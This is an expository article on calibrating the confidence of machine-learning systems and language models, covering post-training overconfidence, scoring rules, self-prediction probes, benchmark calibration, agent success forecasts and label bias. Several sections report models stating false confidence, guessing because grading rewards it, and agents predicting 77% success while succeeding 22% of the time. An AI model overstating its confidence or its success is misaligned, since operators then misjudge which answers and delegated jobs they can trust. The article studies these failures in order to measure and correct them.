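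Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then post-train it to give the kind of answer people want. The first stage uses the negative log-likelihood, the same loss as for classifiers, which pushes token probabilities towards calibration. The second stage can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's ECE on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as the main fault of models trained on human preferences between answers.

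Rewarding right answers can cause this even if the grading is perfect. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which is right. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6. If it chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while always choosing A would make it right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes A's probability towards 1, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

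Training can also make verbalized confidence less reliable. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding right answers but not accurate confidence. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but the ECE of its stated confidence worsened from 0.248 to 0.400. Its AUROC fell from 0.626 to 0.503, about chance level, so an operator could no longer use the stated confidence to judge which answers were likely to be right.

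Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a classifier's confidence, is less suited to a general-purpose model. Jin's group points out that a temperature fitted on questions from one domain often fails in another, and the same model may handle both law and chemistry. The researchers instead change the model's weights through further training, with an objective that discourages it from putting all the probability on one token.

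Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to grading. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Guessing on all of them earns 30 points and produces 70 false statements on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Declining never scores higher than guessing, however unsure the model is, so developers who select models by these scores will select the ones that guess.

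Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so declining is better. The break-even point is a 75% chance, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. An operator makes the same kind of decision when choosing whether to accept an answer unchecked.

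The argument explains guessing better than it explains false confidence. The usual grading would neither penalise nor reward a model for writing "30% sure" next to a guess, so any tendency the model has to write "95%" remains. Removing that tendency requires grading the confidence figure itself.

### Grading the stated confidence

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, grades stated confidence so that giving the true probability earns the best average score. Damani and colleagues (2025) built the Brier score into the reward for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. A response earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. Finlay's group used this method as a baseline.

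Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give their reward as 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. It looks different but is the same rule, because 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest at p = q. With a true chance of 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns only 0.24. The maximum is q², so the model also gains by being right more often. That part matters. With the Brier score alone, a model could answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and collect full marks.

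Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, 88.6% of the wrong answers came with confidence above 70%, and afterwards only 3.9% did. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A system that stated its overall accuracy every time would have scored about 0.23, so the training taught the model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, not just to lower its confidence by the same amount on every answer.

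Finlay and colleagues argue that a reasoning model should state its confidence twice, once after reading the question and again after reasoning and answering, because it has different information at each point. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 6 times. In their method, the target for the first figure is 37.5% in all 16 attempts, the share it got right. The target for the second is 100% in the 6 successful attempts and 0% in the other 10.

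On held-out mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for correctness alone had an ECE of 0.211. Damani's reward reduced this to 0.092 and the two-figure method to 0.028, with accuracy within a percentage point of the correctness-trained model. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the ECEs were similar, at 0.029 with Damani's reward and 0.022 with the two-figure method, and Damani's had slightly better discrimination. A scheme that asked for confidence only before reasoning also had a low ECE, 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508 because the model stated nearly the same confidence, close to the base rate, for every problem.

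### What the models learn from this training

A model could learn to predict its own errors by detecting gaps in its knowledge, or by using some shortcut that works on the training questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They gave ten small open models, from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Alibaba, multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic to answer without written reasoning. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model, with a probe at the end of the network, to read a question and predict the probability that the original model would assign to the correct option. They held out whole topics from training, so a model might be trained on physics and tested on philosophy.

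Before training, the models' written confidence barely correlated with their accuracy, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. Some of the gain may come from replacing written figures with a probe rather than from training, since the comparison changed both at once.

The researchers also examined what the 0.73 consists of by measuring consistency, which is 1 when all the probability sits on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it's wrong. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases, so a figure based on consistency can't show whether the favoured option is right.

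On medical questions, the trained confidence figure mostly followed the consistency of the model's answers. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The figure was about right on questions the model reliably got right, but far too high on many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the rate for blind guessing among four options, although accuracy on many questions was well below that because the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the figure followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

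Distance from the training data seems to explain the difference. The held-out arithmetic questions fell between difficulty levels the models had trained on, whereas ophthalmology and philosophy were new subjects. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the figure tracked consistency instead of accuracy. They also measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the more the figure resembled consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

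Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two things. Early in training they learn to detect how concentrated their own answers are, and this skill carries over to any subject. Later they learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer would from their results, and this doesn't carry over to other kinds. Because training data contain errors, a model can be as sure of something false as of something true, in which case it has no internal sign of the mistake. On unfamiliar subjects, the trained confidence figure therefore still shows an operator when the model is hesitant, but it misses confident mistakes, which a person is also most likely to miss.

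The experiment did not test written reasoning, open-ended answers or the largest models, any of which could change the results. A model that reasons through a problem in writing may run into a contradiction that a one-step answer would not expose.

### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

Other work from 2026 looks more encouraging at first. Finlay and colleagues trained only on mathematics, then tested on three other sets of questions: graduate-level science, trivia, and short factual questions that are hard to get right. The table shows results for their 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the Brier score for assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy on that set.

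| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, correctness training | ECE, two-figure training | Brier, two-figure training | Brier, constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Trivia | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| Hard short facts | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

Calibration error fell sharply on all three new question sets, and most of that drop would be useful to any operator. However, the stated confidence was better than a constant set to the model's overall accuracy only on trivia. On the science questions its AUROC was 0.585, not much better than chance. On the hard facts, the model was right one time in twenty, and its stated confidence was about 30 points too high. The comparison with a constant is a little unfair, because nobody knows the overall accuracy on a new subject in advance. The larger model did better on science,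 with a Brier score of 0.205 against about 0.244 for a constant, but still failed on the hard facts. Swapping the targets of the two confidence figures raised calibration error on all three sets for both models. This supports the researchers' idea that each figure should be trained on a target suited to the information available when the model states it.

Zollo and colleagues developed binary agreement, which uses less computation to estimate how often a model would repeat its answer. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, and it needs only two responses to each practice question. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but many comparisons show how often the model repeats answers that have similar token probabilities. Suppose the token probabilities give a figure of about 0.9 on 200 questions, and the second response matches the first on 140 of them. The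 software then restates 0.9 as 70%, the average rate of agreement. In use, the model answers only once. The researchers also trained a small predictor on the model's hidden state to forecast agreement, and it separates doubtful answers from the rest better than token probabilities do.

With that predictor, ECE averaged 0.110 when the practice and test questions differed in language or subject, compared with 0.175 for raw token probabilities and 0.236 for verbalized confidence. Correcting the token probabilities without the predictor was less robust. It raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140 when the practice questions came from one set of mathematics problems and the test questions from another.

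These results don't contradict those of Yax's group. Binary agreement targets consistency, which is the signal that Yax and colleagues found to carry over, but the limits of that signal carry over too. On the general-knowledge questions, a direct count of agreement among 100 answers still had an ECE of 0.141 in the tests across subjects. More sampling can't remove that error, because it comes from the gap between how often a model repeats an answer and how often that answer is right. Zollo's group acknowledges that if a model is consistently wrong, the predictor will inherit the fault. Neither paper separately measures how many confident, consistent errors its method flags on a new subject, and a low average calibration error can hide many such errors.

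### When the model reasons and rates at once

The usual way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for it together with the answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that this may be a mistake. They searched the hidden states of three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for two directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers in the hidden state. One direction tracked how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, and the other tracked the confidence it wrote out.

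In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual success rate, even when the prompt did not mention confidence. But it was almost unrelated to the direction behind the stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. So the network contained useful information about its likely errors that did not reach the operator.

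The relation between the directions for stated confidence and correctness depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar also found these directions a second way, by comparing average hidden states for high and low cases. The similarity between the directions was up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in one response, meaning that internal states associated with higher stated confidence pointed away from those associated with right answers. The two values come from different layers of the network, so the difference between them somewhat overstates the effect, although the similarity was negative throughout with the combined prompt.

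To fix this, they let the model solve the problem undisturbed, ask for its confidence in a separate run, and adjust the hidden state in that run so that the stated confidence matches the internal accuracy signal. They report calibration four to seven times better. The findings of Yax's group are a reason for some caution, because a probe that seems to detect accuracy may partly be detecting consistency, and would then miss confident errors on new subjects.

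Training can also improve confidence figures given in the same response as the answer. The models in Finlay's experiments gave the answer and both confidence figures together, after training that rewarded accurate figures. On the new subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5 percentage points after it reasoned to a right answer, and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one. These shifts are small but in the right direction. An operator using a model without such training would do well to ask for the rating separately and compare the results.

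### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does because it squares the gap in each bin before averaging.

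| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |

The o3 result is from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and the last three are leaderboard entries of May 1, 2026, as listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, had reached 54.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 39%. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20%, the lowest on the list. Calibration errors have roughly halved since the first models, but more accurate models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered nearly twice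 as many questions correctly as GPT-5 and was no better calibrated.

The way the questions were chosen inflates these errors. The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 1,000 questions at 80% confidence, it would get 200 wrong. A test built from only those 200 would show 0% accuracy at 80% confidence, an error of 80 points, even though the model's confidence was right for the full 1,000. The effect is strongest for the models used in the filter and weaker for later models, though these may still make many of the same mistakes.

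A second problem is that when a model gets nearly every answer on a test wrong, it can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence. Han and colleagues checked for this by replacing each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. o3's calibration error was 36% with the random numbers, close to the 34% with its own confidence. The older o1 did much worse with its own confidence (83%) than with random numbers (45%), because it stated 93% on average. This test suggests that o3's confidence was lower than o1's but hardly more informative.

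A model that almost always states high confidence can look well calibrated on easy questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, o1 stated 100% nearly every time, was right 96% of the time and had a calibration error of only 4%. o3 was equally accurate but stated 84% on average and had an error of 24%. Asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced the error to 9%, so the result can depend heavily on a line in the prompt. An operator who judged the two models on this easy set would prefer o1's confidence, but would prefer o3's on the hard set. Operators therefore need results on questions like their own, with a measure of discrimination as well as the calibration error.

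The models were somewhat less confident on harder problems. Average confidence fell from 84% on the school problems to 55% on the exam for o3, and from 100% to 93% for o1. The benchmark's makers argue that a model should recognise when a question is beyond its ability, but for both models confidence fell much less than accuracy.

### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its operator may want to know beforehand whether the agent will finish the task, and afterwards whether it did. Confidence in single steps doesn't answer either question. If each of 20 steps has an independent 97% chance of going right, the chance that they all do is 54%. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, which raises the chance of success, and sometimes build on it, which makes the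 failure worse. A forecast for the whole task therefore needs to be tested separately against the outcomes of past tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident at every stage, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before the task tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than asking whether the work was correct, gave the best calibration. Barkan and colleagues (2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through a multi-step task.

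If an error is ten times as bad as having to do a check, as assumed earlier, neither 22% nor 77% is high enough to accept the work unchecked. But the forecast would badly mislead an operator who uses it to decide which jobs to delegate. At 77%, the operator would expect the agent to complete seven or eight jobs out of ten, when it would actually complete about two.

A single confidence figure at the end also comes too late to change the outcome. Guo, Gu and colleagues therefore trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, so that software could look the fact up before the model went on. The reward was 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, and q is the chance of being right, the expected reward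 is 3.5q with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q) without it. The marker therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever q is below 4/7, or about 57%.

In their trial, a small probe used the hidden state around each marker to determine whether to trigger a search. The combination sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) to the search step, compared with 15% for the model before training. About 83% of the searches it triggered were for wrong answers. The researchers also report that accuracy rose from 18% to 29% across six sets of questions. That gain may be largely due to formatting, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%, and only that line was graded. The tests covered factual questions, so they don't show whether such a marker would appear at the right moment in a long coding job.

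### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how their models should express uncertainty. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the models to match their confidence to the evidence, admit when they don't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. OpenAI was more concrete in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, before it reorganised the document in October 2026. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

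That ranking departs from the usual exam grading, which gives zero for both declining and being confidently wrong. But a ranking alone isn't enough to determine when a model should decline. If a confident error is only slightly worse than declining, the model should answer even at 20% confidence. If an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, it should answer only above 91%. The right threshold depends on how much an error would harm the operator and how much a right answer would help, which the developer usually doesn't know. The model can instead answer and state its confidence, so that the person who bears the loss can set the threshold.

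## Biased data and wrong features

A system's confidence figures can pass a calibration test and still mislead. Developers usually split one collection of labelled cases at random, training the system on one part and testing it on the rest. Any fault in the collection appears in both parts, so the system learns the fault and the test doesn't reveal it. Testing on more held-out cases from the same source doesn't help. Finding the fault requires comparing the figures with evidence from outside the collection, and the kind of evidence needed depends on the fault.

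### Conditions missing from the sample

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with oblique views from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was 90% confident on the new data but right maybe 25% of the time, and he blamed the training data.

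This is an official's spoken account, and the Air Force has published no data to go with it. Outsiders can't check how many images the test used, whether 90% was an average, or whether the figure was accurate for the original sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the account doesn't show which of them caused the failure. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the result came from "real conditions", but the original report describes only a test.

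Suppose the developers test the program on 1,000 held-out oblique images. It states 90% confidence on each and gets 900 right, so it passes the calibration test. If half the images had been overhead views, which the program got right a quarter of the time, it would have got only 575 right, and the fault would have been obvious. If an error is ten times as bad as having to check an answer, accepting an overhead answer unchecked is on average 7.5 times as bad as checking it.

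A reviewer can look for this fault without running the program, by listing the conditions in which people will use it and counting the held-out cases for each. If a condition has no cases, no evidence supports the program's confidence figure there. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, says such failures arise when the data contain too much of one kind of image and too little from other vantage points. The missing images may be hard to collect. The Air Force, for example, can't easily photograph more Chinese missiles the way a carmaker can film more pedestrians.

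Where cases do exist, developers should report accuracy for each condition separately, so that an analyst working in fog can use the figure for bad weather instead of the overall one. According to Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, the US military's targeting platform, Maven, correctly identified about 60% of objects overall but fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

### Labels that record the wrong thing

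Suppose 90 of 100 patients with the same symptoms are ill, but the hospital's records show only 70 as ill because doctors missed the other 20. A system trained on those records gives each patient a 70% chance of illness. This figure is 20 percentage points too low, but it passes a test on held-out records because they have the same missed diagnoses. A system that gave the correct figure of 90% would fail the test, and its developers would probably lower it to 70%. Retesting the 30 patients recorded as healthy would reveal the error, since 20 of them are ill.

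The label can also accurately record something other than what the operator cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for a care programme. The score's developers used medical costs, which insurers record in detail, as a substitute for medical need, and trained it to predict the next year's costs.

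Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, such as $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than White patients, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their illness. This happened even though the developers had left race out of the inputs.

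The researchers found the bias by comparing the score with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results, none of which had served as the label. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the same kind of model on a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

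Doctors did little to offset the fault, although they saw information from the records of the patients the score referred to them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3% overall if the health system had picked patients at random, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

Some cases have no single right label. If six of ten radiologists see pneumonia on a scan, a majority vote records "pneumonia" and discards the other four opinions. On 100 such scans, a system that assigns pneumonia a 99% probability matches the label every time, but a radiologist picked at random would agree with it only 60% of the time. Neither number is necessarily the chance that the patient has pneumonia, and confirming the disease might take a laboratory test. The developers therefore have to decide whether the system's confidence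 should predict the disease or expert opinion.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Wisdom Dogah measured the effect of majority labels using photographs with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 each. For each pair, people judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then compared the results of both with the spread of human answers on new items. The majority-label temperature had a worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and data. The average difference was only 0.003 for photographs but 0.079 for sentence pairs, where the temperature fitted to the full spread was at least twice as high.

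Something other than the labels may explain part of the difference for sentences. The sentence pairs were unusually ambiguous, and Dogah fitted only the second temperature on pairs from that collection. The models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters. Still, developers can run the same check cheaply by collecting several independent labels for a few hundred cases and comparing the confidence figures with how often people agree.

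### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The right answer often becomes known only if someone acts on the case. A bank learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them. Police records contain the crimes that police detected, so they partly reflect which groups the police watch most closely, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out.

Suppose a system states a 40% chance of cancer for each of 1,000 skin moles. Doctors remove and examine the 500 that look worst to them, and 200 of those, or 40%, are cancerous. The developers have outcomes for only those 500, so the system appears calibrated. But 50 of the unexamined moles are cancerous too, which makes the true rate for all 1,000 25%. The stated 40% is therefore far too high for the patients on whom the system will be used. If the developers instead count every unexamined mole as harmless, the recorded rate is 20%, which is too low.

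The doctors used information that the system lacked, such as how a mole felt or how fast the patient said it had grown, so moles with the same stated confidence had different cancer rates depending on whether a doctor chose them. Because the records lack outcomes for the other 500 moles, on their own they show only that the cancer rate is between 20%, if none of those moles is cancerous, and 70%, if all of them are.

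A random sample of the unchosen cases narrows this range quickly. If doctors examined 100 of the 500 remaining moles, chosen at random, they would expect to find about ten cancers, and the estimate for all 1,000 would usually fall within 3 percentage points of the truth. A bank can similarly check whether its figures are right by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it will lose money on some of these loans.

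### Features that stand in for the disease

Even complete records can mislead when treatment has changed the outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

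Patients with both asthma and pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was highly effective. Held-out patients with asthma had received the same care, so a low predicted risk would have matched their death rate too. Using the prediction to decide who needed a hospital bed would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma who stayed at home would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

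The team found the rule because that system produced rules in plain terms. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors suspected that intensive care explained it. The project's neural networks were more accurate but unreadable. The team could have corrected them for asthma but could not know what similar patterns they contained, so it chose a simpler model for use with patients.

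Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and doctors can inspect and redraw every curve. Its AUROC for separating patients who died from those who survived was 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they tried. The model also contained the asthma pattern, along with lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. An expert can delete the asthma curve or reverse it. But the data contain few untreated patients with asthma, so the new curve depends on the expert's judgement and no held-out test can confirm it.

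A system can also rely on features that have nothing to do with the patient's body. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

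Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that distinction is useless, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A separate network identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital, so covering the token would not have hidden it.

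To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how they divided the cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
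| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the set with equal rates did worst in the ordinary test and best in Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the two tests is large whenever the rates differ sharply. A developer who chose between these networks by their ordinary test results would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

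Zech and colleagues measured discrimination, not calibration, but a confidence figure based on such a shortcut can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary test. A system that recognised the hospital and gave its average rate, 34% or 1%, would be calibrated on held-out X-rays from both hospitals without using anything in the lungs. Testing at an outside hospital would expose this shortcut, but not one that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show one. A network that detects drains will do well at any hospital but miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing it on X-rays without drains would reveal this.

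Current models still take shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on medical multiple-choice questions about images. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, 54.0% without it, and 29.7% with only the answer options. The question text often includes legitimate evidence, such as the patient's history, so the 54.0% is not all due to shortcuts.

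Their editing experiments give more direct evidence. In 306 questions, the right option was longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers rewrote the options to remove that difference, keeping the medical content and the right answer, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also concludes that scores on standard medical image tests overstate how much models use the image. It proposes training models on similar-looking images that have different right answers.

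Wang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results don't show whether the models gave equally high confidence to answers they reached by shortcuts. An operator can test this without labels by removing the image and asking the question again. If the system still reports 90% confidence, that figure depends little on the image.

### Differences hidden inside one figure

A system may also fail to use a feature that matters. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 scans. It is right on all 500 scans where the patient kept still, and on 60% of the 500 that were blurred because the patient moved. It is right on 800 scans overall, so its calibration is perfect, but 80% is too low for the sharp scans and too high for the blurred ones. At the same costs as before, an operator who sees only the 80% will check every scan, although checking the blurred ones would be enough.

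The grouping loss measures this fault. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe it as the spread of true probabilities among cases that receive the same confidence figure. For the Brier score it is an ordinary variance. Both halves are 20 points away from 80%, so it is 0.2² = 0.04. The whole Brier score then divides into three parts:

- **Calibration loss:** 0, since 80% of the answers are right.
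- **Grouping loss:** 0.04, which a system that used the blur could remove.
- **Irreducible loss:** 0.12, the average of 1 × 0 for the sharp scans and 0.6 × 0.4 for the blurred ones.

The total is 0.16. Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss here, because it changes every 80% to the same new number.

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration because nobody knows the true probability for a single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases with similar confidence and use half of them to find a rule that splits them into regions with different success rates. They then measure those rates on the other half and correct for chance differences. The spread between regions gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since differences may remain within each region. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a low estimate doesn't rule one out, because the rule may have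 missed it.

Image networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in their training data. On paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings of the same objects, most of the 15 networks tested had substantial grouping loss. Even after isotonic regression had corrected one network's confidence on average, it remained strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. A language model also had more grouping loss on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later applied the measure to the confidence of language models, where overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out in the average.

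Grouping loss captures only differences that appear in the system's input, such as the blur in the scan. If the two halves instead differed in whether the patient had already taken antibiotics, and the scan didn't show it, the grouping loss would be 0 and the whole 0.16 would count as irreducible, even though a doctor could tell the halves apart by asking the patient. "Irreducible" therefore means that no system could do better with this input.

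### Calibrating within groups

Multicalibration requires confidence figures to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to stop lenders and others from giving everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low score. Such a score can be accurate on average, but it harms the members who would repay. The groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to the groups for women, people over 60 and people scanned on the portable machine.

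To achieve it, software searches the labelled cases for a group and a confidence level where the stated confidence is too high or too low on average, and corrects it for those cases. It then searches again, because correcting one group can make the confidence wrong for another that overlaps with it. In the scan example, it would find that answers given 80% confidence on blurred scans are right 60% of the time and lower their confidence to 60%, then raise the confidence for the sharp scans to 100%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this can be done to any predictor without making it less accurate.

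The usual mathematical definition gives little weight to errors in small groups, because it multiplies each group's error by the group's share of all cases. A 30-point error in a group that makes up 1% of cases contributes only 0.3 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also measures the ECE within each group and reports the worst. Like most practical work, it checks a fixed list of groups defined by recorded attributes.

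Writing that list is difficult, and *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is one reason companies rarely used the method. The paper's version, developed at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees on those features and the current confidence figure to find where the figure is wrong, and stops when further corrections no longer help on held-out cases. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. Among more than 120 models on one internal platform, ECE improved in 86%. In live comparisons, it beat Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models.

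Meta has enormous numbers of labelled cases, but a hospital may have only 2,000. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible combinations, which leaves an average of about two of the hospital's cases for each. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) adds that full multicalibration becomes impractical for predictions over more than a few classes. This matters less for a confidence figure, which concerns only whether an answer is right.

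The method protects only groups that someone can name or that software can compute from the recorded features, however many cases there are. If the hospital doesn't record which machine took a scan, and the image doesn't show it, no search can identify the portable scans.

Multicalibration also treats the labels as correct, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly set aside bias in the data. The health score Obermeyer studied was already well calibrated on cost for both Black and White patients, so multicalibrating it by race would have changed almost nothing. Patients with asthma would have kept their low predicted risk because their recorded death rate was low. The target recogniser had no overhead images in its data, so the method would have had no cases from which to calculate a correction.

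## Why confidence can fail when conditions change

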